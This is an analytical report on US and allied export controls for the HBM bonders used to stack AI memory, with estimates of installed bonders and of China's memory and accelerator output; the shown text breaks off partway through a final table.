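|---|---|---|
| A Korean firm ships from South Korea | No US licence | No US licence |
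| A Dutch firm ships from Malaysia | No US licence | Probably no US licence |
| A Singaporean firm ships from Singapore | No US licence | US licence required |

When the buyer is not a Footnote 5 entity, the result is the same for all three suppliers. The direct product rule that applies to all of China covers TSV etchers and other listed tools, but not machines in 3B991. Those machines are also not covered for many buyers that are on the Entity List for other reasons, because the clause about machines that merely contain a covered chip is in the Footnote 5 rule but not in the older Entity List rules.

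The Korean firm ships from an A:5 country that is not among the 33 exempt ones. For shipments from such countries, the provision requires a licence only for machines in 3B993, and only if the country has no equivalent controls. The firm can therefore ship a 3B991 bonder without a licence, even to a Footnote 5 buyer. If the United States moved bonders to 3B993, the firm would need a licence for that buyer unless South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

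Malaysia is outside Country Group A:5, so stricter rules apply to shipments from there. These rules cover machines in 3B991 if the exporter or its ultimate parent is headquartered outside the 33 exempt countries. The Netherlands is one of the 33, so a Dutch company exporting from Malaysia in its own name needs a licence only for machines in 3B993.

The text is unclear when the exporter is a Malaysian subsidiary with its own head office. Taken literally, it covers a company headquartered in Malaysia even if its parent is Dutch. But the next paragraph sets a lighter rule for companies whose ultimate parent is in an exempt country, and that lighter rule would make little sense if every foreign subsidiary fell under the stricter rule. The Bureau probably meant the lighter rule to apply, but a company like Besi would still want written confirmation before shipping.

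Singapore is outside both A:5 and the 33 exempt countries, so the Singaporean firm needs a licence for a bonder in 3B991. The Bureau reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made machine that needs no licence does the same job, unless the buyer's entry on the list sets a different policy. ASMPT could cite Hanmi's bonders as such machines.

Whether a seller needs a licence can depend on where it ships from. Hanmi can ship a bonder to a Footnote 5 buyer from South Korea without a licence, but would need one to ship it from a warehouse in Singapore. A Japanese firm shipping from Japan would not need a licence, even for a machine in 3B993. ASMPT could not avoid the requirement by assembling a bonder in China, because the rule also covers transfers within the buyer's country by companies with a parent outside the 33 exempt countries.

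For HBM, the rule restricts the wrong supplier, because it applies to ASMPT, which has a small share of that market, and not to Hanmi. It could matter more for processor packaging, where Singapore's toolmakers are much stronger.

Coverage also depends on which Chinese firms carry the footnote. In December 2024, the Bureau did not add CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to the Entity List. On that basis, the Chinese company best placed to make HBM could buy a bonder from any of the three suppliers without a US licence. Adding CXMT with Footnote 5 would restrict sales from Singapore but not Hanmi's shipments from South Korea.

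### Does stacking count as making an advanced chip?

A separate US rule, section 744.23, restricts equipment based on how the buyer will use it. A supplier generally needs a licence to send equipment that is subject to US law to a Chinese facility that makes "advanced-node" chips. For DRAM, the December rule replaced a test based on circuit feature size with two new ones. DRAM now counts as advanced if each memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 µm², roughly a square 44 nm wide, or if the product stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

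The second test applies to the footprint of the whole package or stack, so stacking raises the result. A 24-gigabit die that fills HBM4's footprint of about 141 mm² has a density of

$$\frac{24}{141} \approx 0.17\ \text{gigabits per mm}^2,$$

which is below the threshold. Two such dies reach 0.34, and a stack of twelve reaches 2.04, seven times the threshold. (A note to the definition describes the capacity in giga*bytes*, while the threshold is in giga*bits*. This looks like a drafting error, and a supplier that forgot to convert would wrongly put the twelve-high stack at 0.26.) A memory maker could therefore start with dies that are not legally advanced and produce an advanced chip simply by bonding two of them together.

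But the same section, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, excludes back-end steps "such as assembly, test, or packaging" from production if they do not alter the technology level of the chip. Bonding dies into a stack is assembly in the ordinary sense, and it leaves the circuits on each die unchanged. A supplier could therefore argue that its bonder is exempt as packaging equipment.

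For HBM, the case against the exemption seems stronger. The definition's threshold applies to the stack, and some products meet it only because they are stacked. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said it changed the definition partly to prevent future workarounds, especially in HBM production. If stacking counts as production, even a separate building that only bonds dies could be a facility that makes advanced chips. Otherwise, much depends on whether the building is physically connected to an advanced DRAM factory, since the Bureau treats such a connection as a warning sign.

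The answer would affect few sales now. The end-use rule covers only equipment that is already subject to US law, such as a machine made in the United States or a foreign machine with more than a quarter of its value in controlled American content. A Korean TC bonder sold to a buyer without Footnote 5 usually meets neither condition. For such a buyer, the rule would mainly restrict American equipment used alongside the bonder, such as Applied's half of the Kinex system.

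### Parts for Chinese bonder makers

US rules may do more to stop Chinese firms from building bonders than from buying foreign ones. Section 744.23 also requires a licence for parts and other goods that will help develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. The December rule extended this control beyond equipment for the front end, the stage at which circuits are made on the wafer. Because the control covers entry 3B991, it now applies to goods that will help develop or produce bonders that fit that entry.

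An American company needs a licence to sell a control chip to a Chinese toolmaker for use in a TC bonder, even if it could sell the same chip to a Chinese washing-machine factory without one. The control also covers indirect sales. A seller of an American chip needs a licence if it knows that a German company will build the chip into a position sensor for a Chinese bonder.

This control covers only goods that are subject to US law and appear on the control list, so it does not stop a European sensor with no significant American content or a simple, unlisted American part. It also depends on what the seller knows. Industrial chips pass through many distributors, and a toolmaker that needs a few hundred could order them through another company.

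A temporary general licence gives some relief to foreign toolmakers with factories in China. It allows less sensitive American goods to go into equipment made there at the direction of a company from the United States or a country in group A:5 or A:6 (Singapore is in A:6). Under the December text, the licence expires on 31 December 2026. If it lapses, ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa could need individual licences for American parts they use in bonders built in China.

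### The ban on HBM

The strictest control related to bonding applies to the finished product. Since the end of 2024, a supplier has needed a licence to send HBM to China if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its footprint. An HBM4 stack with 2,000 GB/s on 141 mm² comes to

$$\frac{2000}{141} \approx 14\ \text{GB/s per mm}^2.$$

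The Bureau said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It used density instead of total bandwidth so that chip designers couldn't avoid the control by using many small stacks.

The figure of 3.3 that sometimes appears in descriptions of the ban is the upper limit for a licence exception. An older HBM2 stack with 256 GB/s on about 92 mm² has a density of 2.8, so it needs a licence in principle but could qualify for the exception. The conditions are tight:

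- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an A:5 country and must not have a Chinese parent.
- The designer of the final chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site.
- The finished package must normally stay below the US thresholds for advanced processors.
- If the packaging site has no headquarters in the United States or a partner country, it must send the packages back to the seller, who counts the stacks. A discrepancy above 1% has to be resolved before further sales.

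Chinese companies and their subsidiaries abroad face a presumption of denial for anything above 3.3. A foreign company with a plant in China gets a presumption of approval, since the Bureau is more worried about who controls the work than where it takes place.

Unlike the rules on bonders, the HBM ban covers shipments from South Korea by Korean companies. Samsung needs a US licence to send a modern HBM stack from South Korea to a Chinese chip designer, but Hanmi doesn't need one to send a bonder for making such stacks from South Korea to China. Chinese firms had less need for bonders when they could buy the memory. The ban gives them a strong reason to buy bonders, and the current rules largely allow it.

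The ban does not cover HBM that is already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Logic circuits in a stack's base die are not enough to exempt it. An exempt package falls under the processor rules instead, which are based on total processing performance, the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A data-centre chip reaches the main threshold at 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance per unit of area is also high enough. NVIDIA's Rubin, with 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, scores at least 64,000.

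Under the December text, the processor entry does not require a licence to ship a processor with modern HBM to China if the processor stays below both these thresholds and a lower set for less powerful chips. Chinese buyers therefore have a legal source of HBM in addition to any smuggled supply, but the memory comes attached to another company's processor and would be difficult to remove intact and reuse.

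### Allied rules and Hanmi's sales to China

The US exempts Japan and the Netherlands on the assumption that their governments can control important tools themselves. Both already control wafer-processing tools. In July 2023, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. The Netherlands began controlling lithography and deposition tools that September and added measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Neither government aimed these measures at bonders. South Korea and Singapore have traditionally based their lists on those agreed by groups of countries, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar's entries for chipmaking equipment also concentrate on wafers and masks. Any of the four governments can add bonders to its national list without waiting for the others.

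Hanmi's case suggests that companies may restrict sales before governments do, though the evidence is thin. According to an unconfirmed Chinese report from May 2025, Hanmi would stop shipping TC bonders to China. The December 2024 rule did not require this, since Hanmi's shipments from South Korea needed no US licence. If Hanmi did stop, it had another reason, perhaps government pressure, the wishes of its largest customers or fear of later restrictions.

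In March 2026, however, Hanmi was still discussing Chinese demand for its products, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent withdrawal. This doesn't prove that Hanmi was delivering HBM bonders, because the demand may not have led to shipments and the company sells other machines. Most likely, Hanmi had either never fully stopped or wanted to keep the option of returning. A voluntary halt gives other governments little assurance, because Hanmi can reverse it without permission.

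## How much can the bonders already installed produce?

A factory can keep running the bonders it already owns, so the effect of restricting new sales depends on how much those machines can make. The three large HBM makers probably own between 500 and 800 TC bonders for stacking memory. Making the HBM for a million leading accelerators a year takes roughly 15 to 60 of them, depending mainly on how fast they run. China may have anywhere from 10 to 100 of these bonders.

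All of these are estimates, because memory makers do not publish how many bonders they own or how fast the machines work in production.

### Counting the machines

Reports of bonder orders often give only the total value, so estimating the number of machines requires dividing by a price per machine. Hong (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*, estimates that SK hynix's June 2026 order covered about 15 machines at roughly 3 billion won ($2.0 million) each. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025) gives a price of about 4 billion won ($2.7 million) each for the seven ASMPT machines, each with two bond heads, that SK hynix ordered in November 2025. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers* reports an order for 12 Hanwha machines at a total of $29.6 million, or about $2.5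 million each.

Other TC bonders can cost much more or less. Besi sold five of its most advanced model for $20 million in 2025, or $4 million each, according to *Besi’s balancing act to secure its leading position in hybrid bonding* (Raaijmakers, 2025). In 2022, Patel put the price of an advanced TC bonder at about $1.25 million.

The estimated number of machines depends heavily on the price assumed. World revenue from TC bonders for HBM was about $348 million in the first nine months of 2025, which would be 278 machines at Patel's price but only 87 at Besi's. The SK hynix orders are the best guide to price because they are recent and for HBM, and at their prices the total would be about 130 to 170 machines.

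The same method works for individual buyers. SK hynix ordered 358.7 billion won worth of bonders from Hanmi between mid-2023 and June 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, HBM TC Bonder SK Hynix Cumulative Orders 358.7 Billion Won*. Hanmi later raised its prices for SK hynix by 25 to 28%, according to Wang's *The TC Bonder Drama* (2025), so the earlier machines may have cost about 2.4 billion won each. Wang also reports that Micron took dozens of Hanmi bonders in 2024 and ordered around 50 in 2025, with 20 to 30 more possible. TrendForce reported in June 2024 that SEMES had delivered nearly 100 bonders to Samsung in a year.

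| Buyer | Supplier and period | Machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Hanmi, mid-2023 to June 2024 | 120–150 | Order value, at 3.0 or 2.4 billion won each |
| SK hynix | Hanmi, May 2025 and June 2026 | 30 | Two orders of about 15 |
| SK hynix | ASMPT, October 2024 and November 2025 | 31–55 | "Dozens", then seven |
| SK hynix | Hanwha, 2025 | 12 | Reported number |
| Micron | Hanmi, 2024 | 24–48 | "Dozens" |
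| Micron | Hanmi, 2025 | 50–80 | About 50, plus a possible second order |
| Samsung | SEMES, mid-2023 to mid-2024 | 100 | Reported deliveries |
| Samsung | SEMES, January–September 2025 | 17–23 | Revenue of $46 million, at $2.7 or $2.0 million each |

If "dozens" means 24 to 48, these orders total 384 to 498 machines. The list leaves out everything delivered before mid-2023, although Hanmi had supplied SK hynix since 2017. It also leaves out SEMES's deliveries in late 2024 and all the Japanese machines that Samsung and Micron bought. TrendForce expected SK hynix to order about 100 more bonders in March 2026, and the table includes only 15 of those.

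An allowance of 100 to 300 for the missing machines gives the range of 500 to 800. The allowance is the weakest input because it rests on judgment, not disclosed orders. Some installed machines may also be idle. In December 2025, SK hynix was using about 50 bonders for HBM4, roughly half of them from ASMPT and none from Hanwha.

MarketPublishers, a seller of market reports, gives a much lower count of 152 HBM bonders sold worldwide in 2024, at about $1.2 million each, or $182 million in total. SK hynix placed orders worth about $185 million with Hanmi in the first half of 2024 alone, so the count is almost certainly too low.

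The total for all TC bonders is larger, probably well over 1,000, because processor packaging uses them too. ASMPT alone reports more than 500. It shipped its 250th in February 2021 (ASMPT, 2021), long before its large HBM orders from SK hynix, so most of its machines are probably in processor packaging.

Hanmi's factory capacity is a poor guide to how many machines are in use. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch 2.5D TC Bonders, Eyeing Strong Growth in 2024-26* (2024) reported a plan to raise capacity from 264 bonders a year to 420 in 2025. Hanmi then expected sales of 1.2 trillion won for 2025, but it sold less than half of that. But if Hanmi really can build 420 machines a year, customers with enough warning of a ban could stock up quickly.

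Hsiao (2026) reports in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* that Hanmi has warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027. Such a warning also benefits Hanmi by encouraging customers to order early.

### Machines in China

No Chinese memory maker has disclosed a bonder order. In April 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that Chinese orders were rising as the country increased production of HBM2, an older generation, but the report gave no numbers.

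Hanmi's revenue gives a rough upper limit on its sales to China in the first nine months of 2025. The Asia Business Daily puts its HBM bonder revenue for the period at about 366 billion won. SK hynix's order in May accounts for 42.8 billion. If Micron took 50 machines at 3 billion won each, about 173 billion remains, enough for 58 machines. If Micron took 80 and paid 4 billion each, almost nothing remains. Hanmi could therefore have sold Chinese firms anything from zero to about 60 HBM bonders in those months. (Revenue can also come from orders placed the year before, so even the upper limit is approximate.)

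ASMPT and Yamaha each earned less than $20 million from HBM bonders in the same period, which is equivalent to at most ten machines each, and some of those went to buyers outside China. Adding an allowance for earlier purchases gives a range of about ten to a hundred bonders in China. The lower end assumes that a firm producing HBM2 in volume owns at least a small production line.

### From machines to stacks

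The number of good stacks that a group of identical bonders can make in a year is

$$S = \frac{m\,r\,h\,Y}{n},$$

where $m$ is the number of machines, $r$ is the number of dies each one places per hour, $h$ is its operating hours per year, $Y$ is the share of stacks that work, and $n$ is the number of dies in a stack.

A million accelerators, each with eight twelve-high stacks, need 96 million placements. If each bonder runs for 7,000 hours a year, or 80% of the time, and every stack works, finishing them in a year takes about 137 machines at 100 placements an hour, or about 27 at 500.

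Patel gives 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for an advanced TC bonder. Imec (2015) reported more than 1,000 an hour from a Besi machine with two heads, while older methods took over a minute per die. Kulicke & Soffa's *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016) gives 1,236 to 1,726 an hour for a two-headed machine pressing dies through film. The slowest published example, Garrou's wafer of four-die stacks from 2016, works out at no more than about 260 placements an hour.

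The last column of the next table assumes that each bond succeeds with a probability of 0.99, so that 88.6% of twelve-high stacks work.

| Placements per hour | Source | Machines needed, perfect yield | Machines needed, 88.6% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Assumed | 137 | 155 |
| 260 | Garrou's example | 53 | 60 |
| 500 | Patel, lower figure | 27 | 31 |
| 1,000 | Patel, upper figure | 14 | 15 |
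| 1,236 | Kulicke & Soffa, film | 11 | 13 |
| 1,726 | Kulicke & Soffa, film with faster handling | 8 | 9 |

Speed matters far more than yield, because a yield of 50% would only double the number of machines needed, while published speeds differ by a factor of almost seven. The published speeds are also old, and toolmakers measured several of them under favourable conditions. HBM4 dies are thinner than the dies of ten years ago and need more careful placement, which probably slows the machines down. But newer heads heat and cool faster, which speeds the machines up.

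Memory makers don't publish how many stacks they ship, so world output can only be checked indirectly. At 500 placements an hour and 88.6% yield, 500 bonders could make the HBM for about 16 million Rubin-sized accelerators a year. If each accelerator draws around 2 kilowatts, running them all would take 32 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom. The industry is unlikely to be adding that much demand in a year. Either the average bonder places fewer than 500 dies an hour, or many of the bonders are idle or working on older and smaller products.

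SK hynix's purchases also suggest a speed of a few hundred an hour. At 500 an hour, its 50 HBM4 bonders could supply about 1.6 million accelerators a year, and 100 more would raise that to 4.8 million, a believable target for the largest HBM maker. At 1,000 an hour, the 150 machines could supply 9.7 million, and it is harder to see why SK hynix would want that much capacity. This is only suggestive, since a company may also buy spare machines or plan for taller stacks.

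Even if each bond made in China had only a 98% chance of succeeding, which gives a twelve-high yield of 78%, ten bonders could supply between 150,000 and 290,000 accelerators a year at 260 to 500 placements an hour. A hundred bonders could supply ten times as many. These figures assume that Chinese firms have enough suitable DRAM dies and know how to stack them twelve high.

### Getting more from old machines

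A factory can raise output without buying more bonders. Heating and cooling take 71% of the cycle in Kulicke & Soffa's example of the film process, so the easiest way to save time is to change the temperature less. The head normally has to cool to 80 °C before it picks up the next die, because the film becomes sticky and easily damaged above that. Kulicke & Soffa developed a way to hand over the die at 150 °C, which raised the rate by 40%, from 1,236 dies an hour to 1,726.

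The company found a similar saving in processes that use flux, where printing flux onto the surface below instead of dipping each die cut the cycle from 6.9 seconds to 4.8. Both results come from a seller's demonstrations, and a memory maker might not get the full gain on thin HBM dies. But a ban on new machines would not stop a factory from making these changes itself.

Bonders can also be moved to HBM from other work. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD Series* describes a TC bonder that customers can set up on site for strips, single substrates or whole wafers, so a machine that now attaches processors to substrates might be able to stack memory on a wafer. At 500 placements an hour, every hundred machines converted could add HBM for about 3.2 million accelerators a year. The owner would need the right wafer-handling parts, would have to develop and test a new process, probably with ASMPT's help, and would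 lose the machines' packaging output.

Ordinary flip-chip bonders are less promising. *8800 CHAMEO*, a page on Moov's used-equipment marketplace, describes a Besi flip-chip machine with a thermocompression option and an accuracy of 6 µm, nearly a third of the width of a 20 µm microbump.

Better machines do reach the second-hand market. *Besi / Datacon 8800 TC Die Bonder*, a listing the dealer Bridgetronic last confirmed in 2020, advertised a two-headed TC bonder accurate to 2 µm, with a speed of up to 1,000 dies an hour. The listing gives a minimum die thickness of 50 µm, although thinner dies seem to have been an option. Such a machine could plausibly stack eight-high HBM, but a twelve-high stack needs dies of about 44 µm or less.

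One old listing shows that a dealer can own a capable bonder, though not how many used bonders are for sale. A control that binds only manufacturers would therefore miss sales by dealers. Governments would have to license resales and transfers as well, and they would need to know where the old machines are.

### When an old machine stops being useful

Age alone does not make a bonder obsolete, and a ten-year-old design can come close to what HBM4 needs. Kulicke & Soffa's target specification for the end of 2016 included dies as thin as 30 µm, thinner than those in many current stacks, and an accuracy of 1.5 µm. The bond head was to be 38 mm square, easily large enough for an HBM4 die, which measures at most 12.8 by 11 mm. However, the specification was for a machine that places dies on substrates, and meeting it on paper does not guarantee a good yield on a sixteen-high stack.

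Finer pitch is the hardest problem for old machines. As contacts get smaller and closer together, the same placement error becomes larger relative to each contact, and process changes can't make up for a machine that can't align the dies. An owner could replace cameras or heads to get closer to the 0.8 µm that Eitan promises for new machines, but beyond some point that would amount to rebuilding the machine.

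Taller stacks reduce output more gradually. A bonder that places 500 dies an hour, with a 0.995 probability of success for each placement, would make about 275,000 good twelve-high stacks a year. If thinner dies lowered that probability to 0.98 at sixteen-high, it would make only 158,000, or 42% fewer. Each of those stacks would hold a third more memory, so total memory output would fall by 23%. A maker with no access to newer machines could avoid much of the loss by staying with twelve-high stacks.

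Hanmi designed its Wide TC Bonder for larger memory dies. A machine built for processors may already have a large enough head for them, since processor dies are often bigger than memory dies.

Hanmi's chairman said in July 2025 that the company's TC bonders were sufficient for HBM4 and HBM5, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Reportedly Eyes Hybrid Bonders by 2027* (2025). His statement may not apply to the machines Hanmi has already sold, because Hanmi launched a new model for HBM4 and memory makers have been buying it. ASMPT also says the timing of its memory customers' orders depends on when they introduce HBM4. Memory makers evidently prefer new machines for a new product, even if older ones could make it at a lower yield.

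Cost is a reason to keep the existing TC bonders. The chairman put the price of a hybrid bonder at more than 10 billion won, so replacing 500 TC bonders one for one would cost over 5 trillion won, or about $3.4 billion. TrendForce has also relayed an estimate of 4 billion won per hybrid bonder, which would reduce the total to 2 trillion won. A hybrid bonder may place more dies per hour, which would reduce the number needed.

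### Refusing service and parts

A toolmaker can put pressure on a customer by cutting back support for machines it has already installed. In April 2025, Hanmi withdrew about 60 engineers from SK hynix after the memory maker bought bonders from Hanwha. Hanmi also started charging for maintenance that had been free. DIGITIMES called the withdrawal unprecedented for the chip equipment industry.

Tsai and Wang report in *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order resolves* that the engineers went back after SK hynix placed a $30.7 million order. The value matches the 42.8 billion won order of May 2025, so the service dispute probably lasted only weeks. The order shows that SK hynix valued the engineers, though it may have needed the machines anyway. There is no sign that HBM output fell, but most faults would take longer than a few weeks to build up.

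Suppliers treat service as important. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Silver Phoenix' TC Bonder Team Dedicated to HBM4 Production* describes a team of more than 50 specialists who maintain and fine-tune Hanmi's HBM4 bonders. The same newspaper's *Hanwha Semitek Opens Technology Center Next to SK Hynix* reports that Hanwha opened a technology centre near SK hynix's Icheon site and promised frequent inspections.

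In a harsher case involving other chipmaking tools, American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, after new US rules in October 2022. YMTC kept producing chips but had more trouble expanding. It lost access to new tools at the same time, so its experience doesn't show how much the loss of service alone mattered. Bonders may also be easier to maintain than the etching and deposition tools YMTC used, because they don't work with corrosive gases in a vacuum.

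The installed bonders' weak point is probably the bond head. At 500 placements an hour, each head of a two-headed machine heats up and cools down 1.75 million times a year. Heaters and the nozzles that hold the dies must wear out, and a bonder can't work without them. But these parts are small, so they are easier to smuggle than whole machines. An owner can also store spares, take them from other machines or pay a local firm to copy them.

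The size of the effect is uncertain, but the output formula gives some idea. If poor maintenance cut operating hours from 7,000 to 5,000 a year, output would fall by 29%. If the probability that each bond succeeds also dropped from 0.99 to 0.98, the output of twelve-high stacks would fall by 37% in total. If one machine in ten broke down for good every year, 73% would still be running after three years. Refusing service and parts could therefore reduce output substantially over several years, but would probably not stop production.

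The loss would probably be greatest when a factory changes products. A team that has made eight-high stacks for two years knows its machines' settings and common faults. But moving to twelve-high stacks means finding new settings for thinner dies, a problem the toolmaker's engineers have often solved for another customer.

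## Is bonding the step that limits AI chip output?

Withholding bonders reduces AI chip output only if bonding is, or becomes, the step that limits production. In 2026 it probably wasn't, in China or elsewhere. Chinese firms were short of HBM mainly because CXMT made few DRAM dies for it and most of those dies probably failed their tests. Elsewhere, memory makers lacked DRAM capacity. Bonding could become the limit from 2027 as more DRAM goes into HBM.

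### Four steps in a row

Suppose a country makes accelerators in four steps. The table shows how many accelerators a year, in thousands, each step could support.

| Step | Now | Now, with 40% fewer stacking bonders | In two years, if it can't buy bonders | In two years, if it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| DRAM dies | 40 | 40 | 85 | 85 |
| Stacking | 70 | 42 | 70 | 110 |
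| Packaging | 90 | 90 | 110 | 110 |
| **Output** | **40** | **40** | **70** | **85** |

At first the country has DRAM for only 40,000 accelerators, so losing 40% of its stacking bonders does not reduce its accelerator output. Two years later it has twice as much DRAM, and a ban on new bonders cuts output by 15,000 accelerators a year, or 18%.

The example leaves out how bonders affect yield. If 30% of stacks fail and better bonders reduce that to 10%, the same DRAM produces 29% more good stacks. In the first year, the country would then make 51,000 accelerators instead of 40,000. A ban on better bonders can therefore reduce a country's output even if, as in this example, it has more bonders than it needs.

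### Processor dies and HBM in China

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes processor dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced wafers would grow from 45,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it could pair all of China's advanced processor capacity with HBM, but they expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. SMIC also has to make phone chips and other firms' processors, but a tenth of that capacity would still supply more dies than the memory could support.

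Three estimates of China's HBM output in 2026 differ widely. The table converts them to stacks.

| Estimate | Published | Stacks | Accelerators | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2 million | 250,000–300,000 | Forecast of CXMT's capacity and yield |
| Grunewald and Akula | February 2026 | 7 million | 600,000 | "Best guess", with eight stacks per chip and 70% of packages working |
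| Epoch AI | 2026 | About 1 million, for Huawei alone | 240,000 | Wafer forecasts from SemiAnalysis, adjusted for timing |

The highest estimate comes from Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*. They write of 7 million "dies" but must mean stacks, because 600,000 chips with eight stacks each need 6.9 million stacks at a 70% yield. The research group Epoch AI assumes four stacks per chip because it expects Huawei to use Chinese HBM in a newer accelerator, the Ascend 950DT.

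Much of the difference may come from timing. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, put CXMT's HBM production at about 5,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expect 30,000 at the end of 2026. They assume that 35% of the dies pass their tests and that 70% of the eight-high stacks then work, for an overall yield of about 25%. If a wafer holds around 600 HBM dies, 30,000 wafers a month would produce

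$$30{,}000 \times 12 \times \frac{600 \times 0.35}{8} \times 0.70 \approx 6.6\ \text{million stacks a year}.$$

That is close to Grunewald and Akula's figure, but CXMT would reach this rate only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Epoch AI says that allowing for these delays cuts its 2026 estimate by three quarters.

The lower estimates are more credible. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI's figure even includes some unconfirmed output from XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan. However, the two low estimates are not fully independent, because Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, supplied the wafer forecasts that Epoch AI used.

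CXMT's yield is slightly better documented. In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cited two unnamed people who put it at 20 to 30% for HBM3E, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. Wang and colleagues' figure of 25% is within that range, but it is for the older HBM3.

### Is the problem the dies or the bonding?

All three groups think HBM limits Chinese accelerator production, but none says that a lack of bonders limits HBM. Wang and colleagues call die stacking the major obstacle, but in their model, DRAM dies that fail their tests cause a larger loss than stacking does. If every stack worked, CXMT would get 43% more HBM from the same wafers. If 85% of its dies passed their tests, as is normal for a mature version of this DRAM process, it would get 2.4 times as much.

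Some of the stacking losses also have little to do with the machine. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, reports that CXMT is adopting MR-MUF and needs a suitable molding compound. SK hynix developed its compound over years with the Japanese firm Namics and has exclusive rights to it. Zakaria expects bonding to be a short-term stumbling block, and sees lithography and the base die as the lasting problems from HBM4 onwards. (Wang and colleagues consider it still unclear whether CXMT uses MR-MUF or film.)

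Patel and colleagues describe Hanmi's bonders for HBM3 as restricted but "not that instrumental", because a factory can run older machines more slowly at little extra cost. US rules did not in fact stop Hanmi from shipping bonders from South Korea, but the point about older machines doesn't depend on whether Hanmi's were restricted.

Their view holds up for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate gives Huawei three-quarters of CXMT's output, which implies about 1.3 million Chinese stacks in total. With eight dies per stack and 30% of stacks failing, making them takes about 15 million placements. Four to eight bonders could do this at 260 to 500 placements an hour, and China probably has between 10 and 100.

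The margin shrinks quickly if CXMT expands as forecast. The next table uses Wang and colleagues' wafer forecasts, the same placement speeds and 600 dies per wafer. Every good die needs one placement, so a higher DRAM yield requires more bonders.

| End of year | DRAM wafers a month for HBM | Bonders needed if 35% of dies are good | Bonders needed if 60% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 22–42 | 37–71 |
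| 2027 | 55,000 | 40–76 | 68–131 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 72–138 | 123–237 |

If China has only ten or twenty bonders, stacking could become the limit around the end of 2026. If it has a hundred fast ones, it might have enough until 2028. The number of machines in China is therefore the most important unknown, and neither CXMT nor its packaging partners publish it.

CXMT is building an HBM packaging factory in Shanghai that might show whether bonding limits AI chip output. The factory will cost at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion) and is due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives its capacity as about 30,000 "units" a month. If these are stacks, the factory could supply only 90,000 Ascend 950DTs a year, and stacking would limit output far more than any other step. They are more likely wafers, because the number matches the forecast for how many DRAM wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. In that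 case, CXMT must already have ordered, or be about to order, several dozen bonders.

### Through-silicon vias, packaging and test

A DRAM factory can't switch to HBM without extra tools for TSVs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary DRAM lines, and that well-targeted sanctions could slow the conversion "massively". They thought Japanese suppliers could still sell CXMT the best TSV tools. Zakaria writes that the Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises an etcher for holes as narrow as 1 µm, finer than the 3 to 5 µm that HBM needs, but warns that Chinese specifications may be exaggerated. According to an analysis cited by Grunewald and Akula, CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

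A lack of TSV tools could explain why CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. But CXMT also has a commercial reason to favour ordinary DRAM, which earns it higher margins than HBM and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. Part of China's HBM shortage is therefore CXMT's choice, and Wang and colleagues expect the government to push the company towards HBM.

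2.5D packaging comes after stacking. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages work, and Grunewald and Akula assume 70%, so packaging wastes a good deal of scarce memory. Neither source estimates how many packages Chinese firms could make. Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the limit and notes that its figures would be upper bounds if packaging or processor dies ran out first.

Indirect evidence suggests that bonding won't limit China's AI chip output. Asia Times points out that China has a large and technically advanced packaging industry. According to TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026), firms announced nearly ten large packaging projects between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan ($6 billion). But some of this investment is for cars and other uses, and new factories don't add output in the year a firm announces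 them.

Very little is public about testing. A forum post by tokenanalyst, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, describes a new plant for probe cards, the arrays of fine needles that touch a die's contacts during a test. The plant is due to reach full output in 2028. That suggests demand for HBM testing is growing, but not that testing limits production now.

### Memory that no Chinese firm had to stack

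Most of the accelerators Huawei makes in 2026 do not depend on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates total production at 1.5 million units, which matches a figure reported by the Wall Street Journal, and breaks that total down by source of memory.

| Memory | Accelerator | Units | Who stacks the HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Nobody, if Epoch AI is right |
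| Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign makers |
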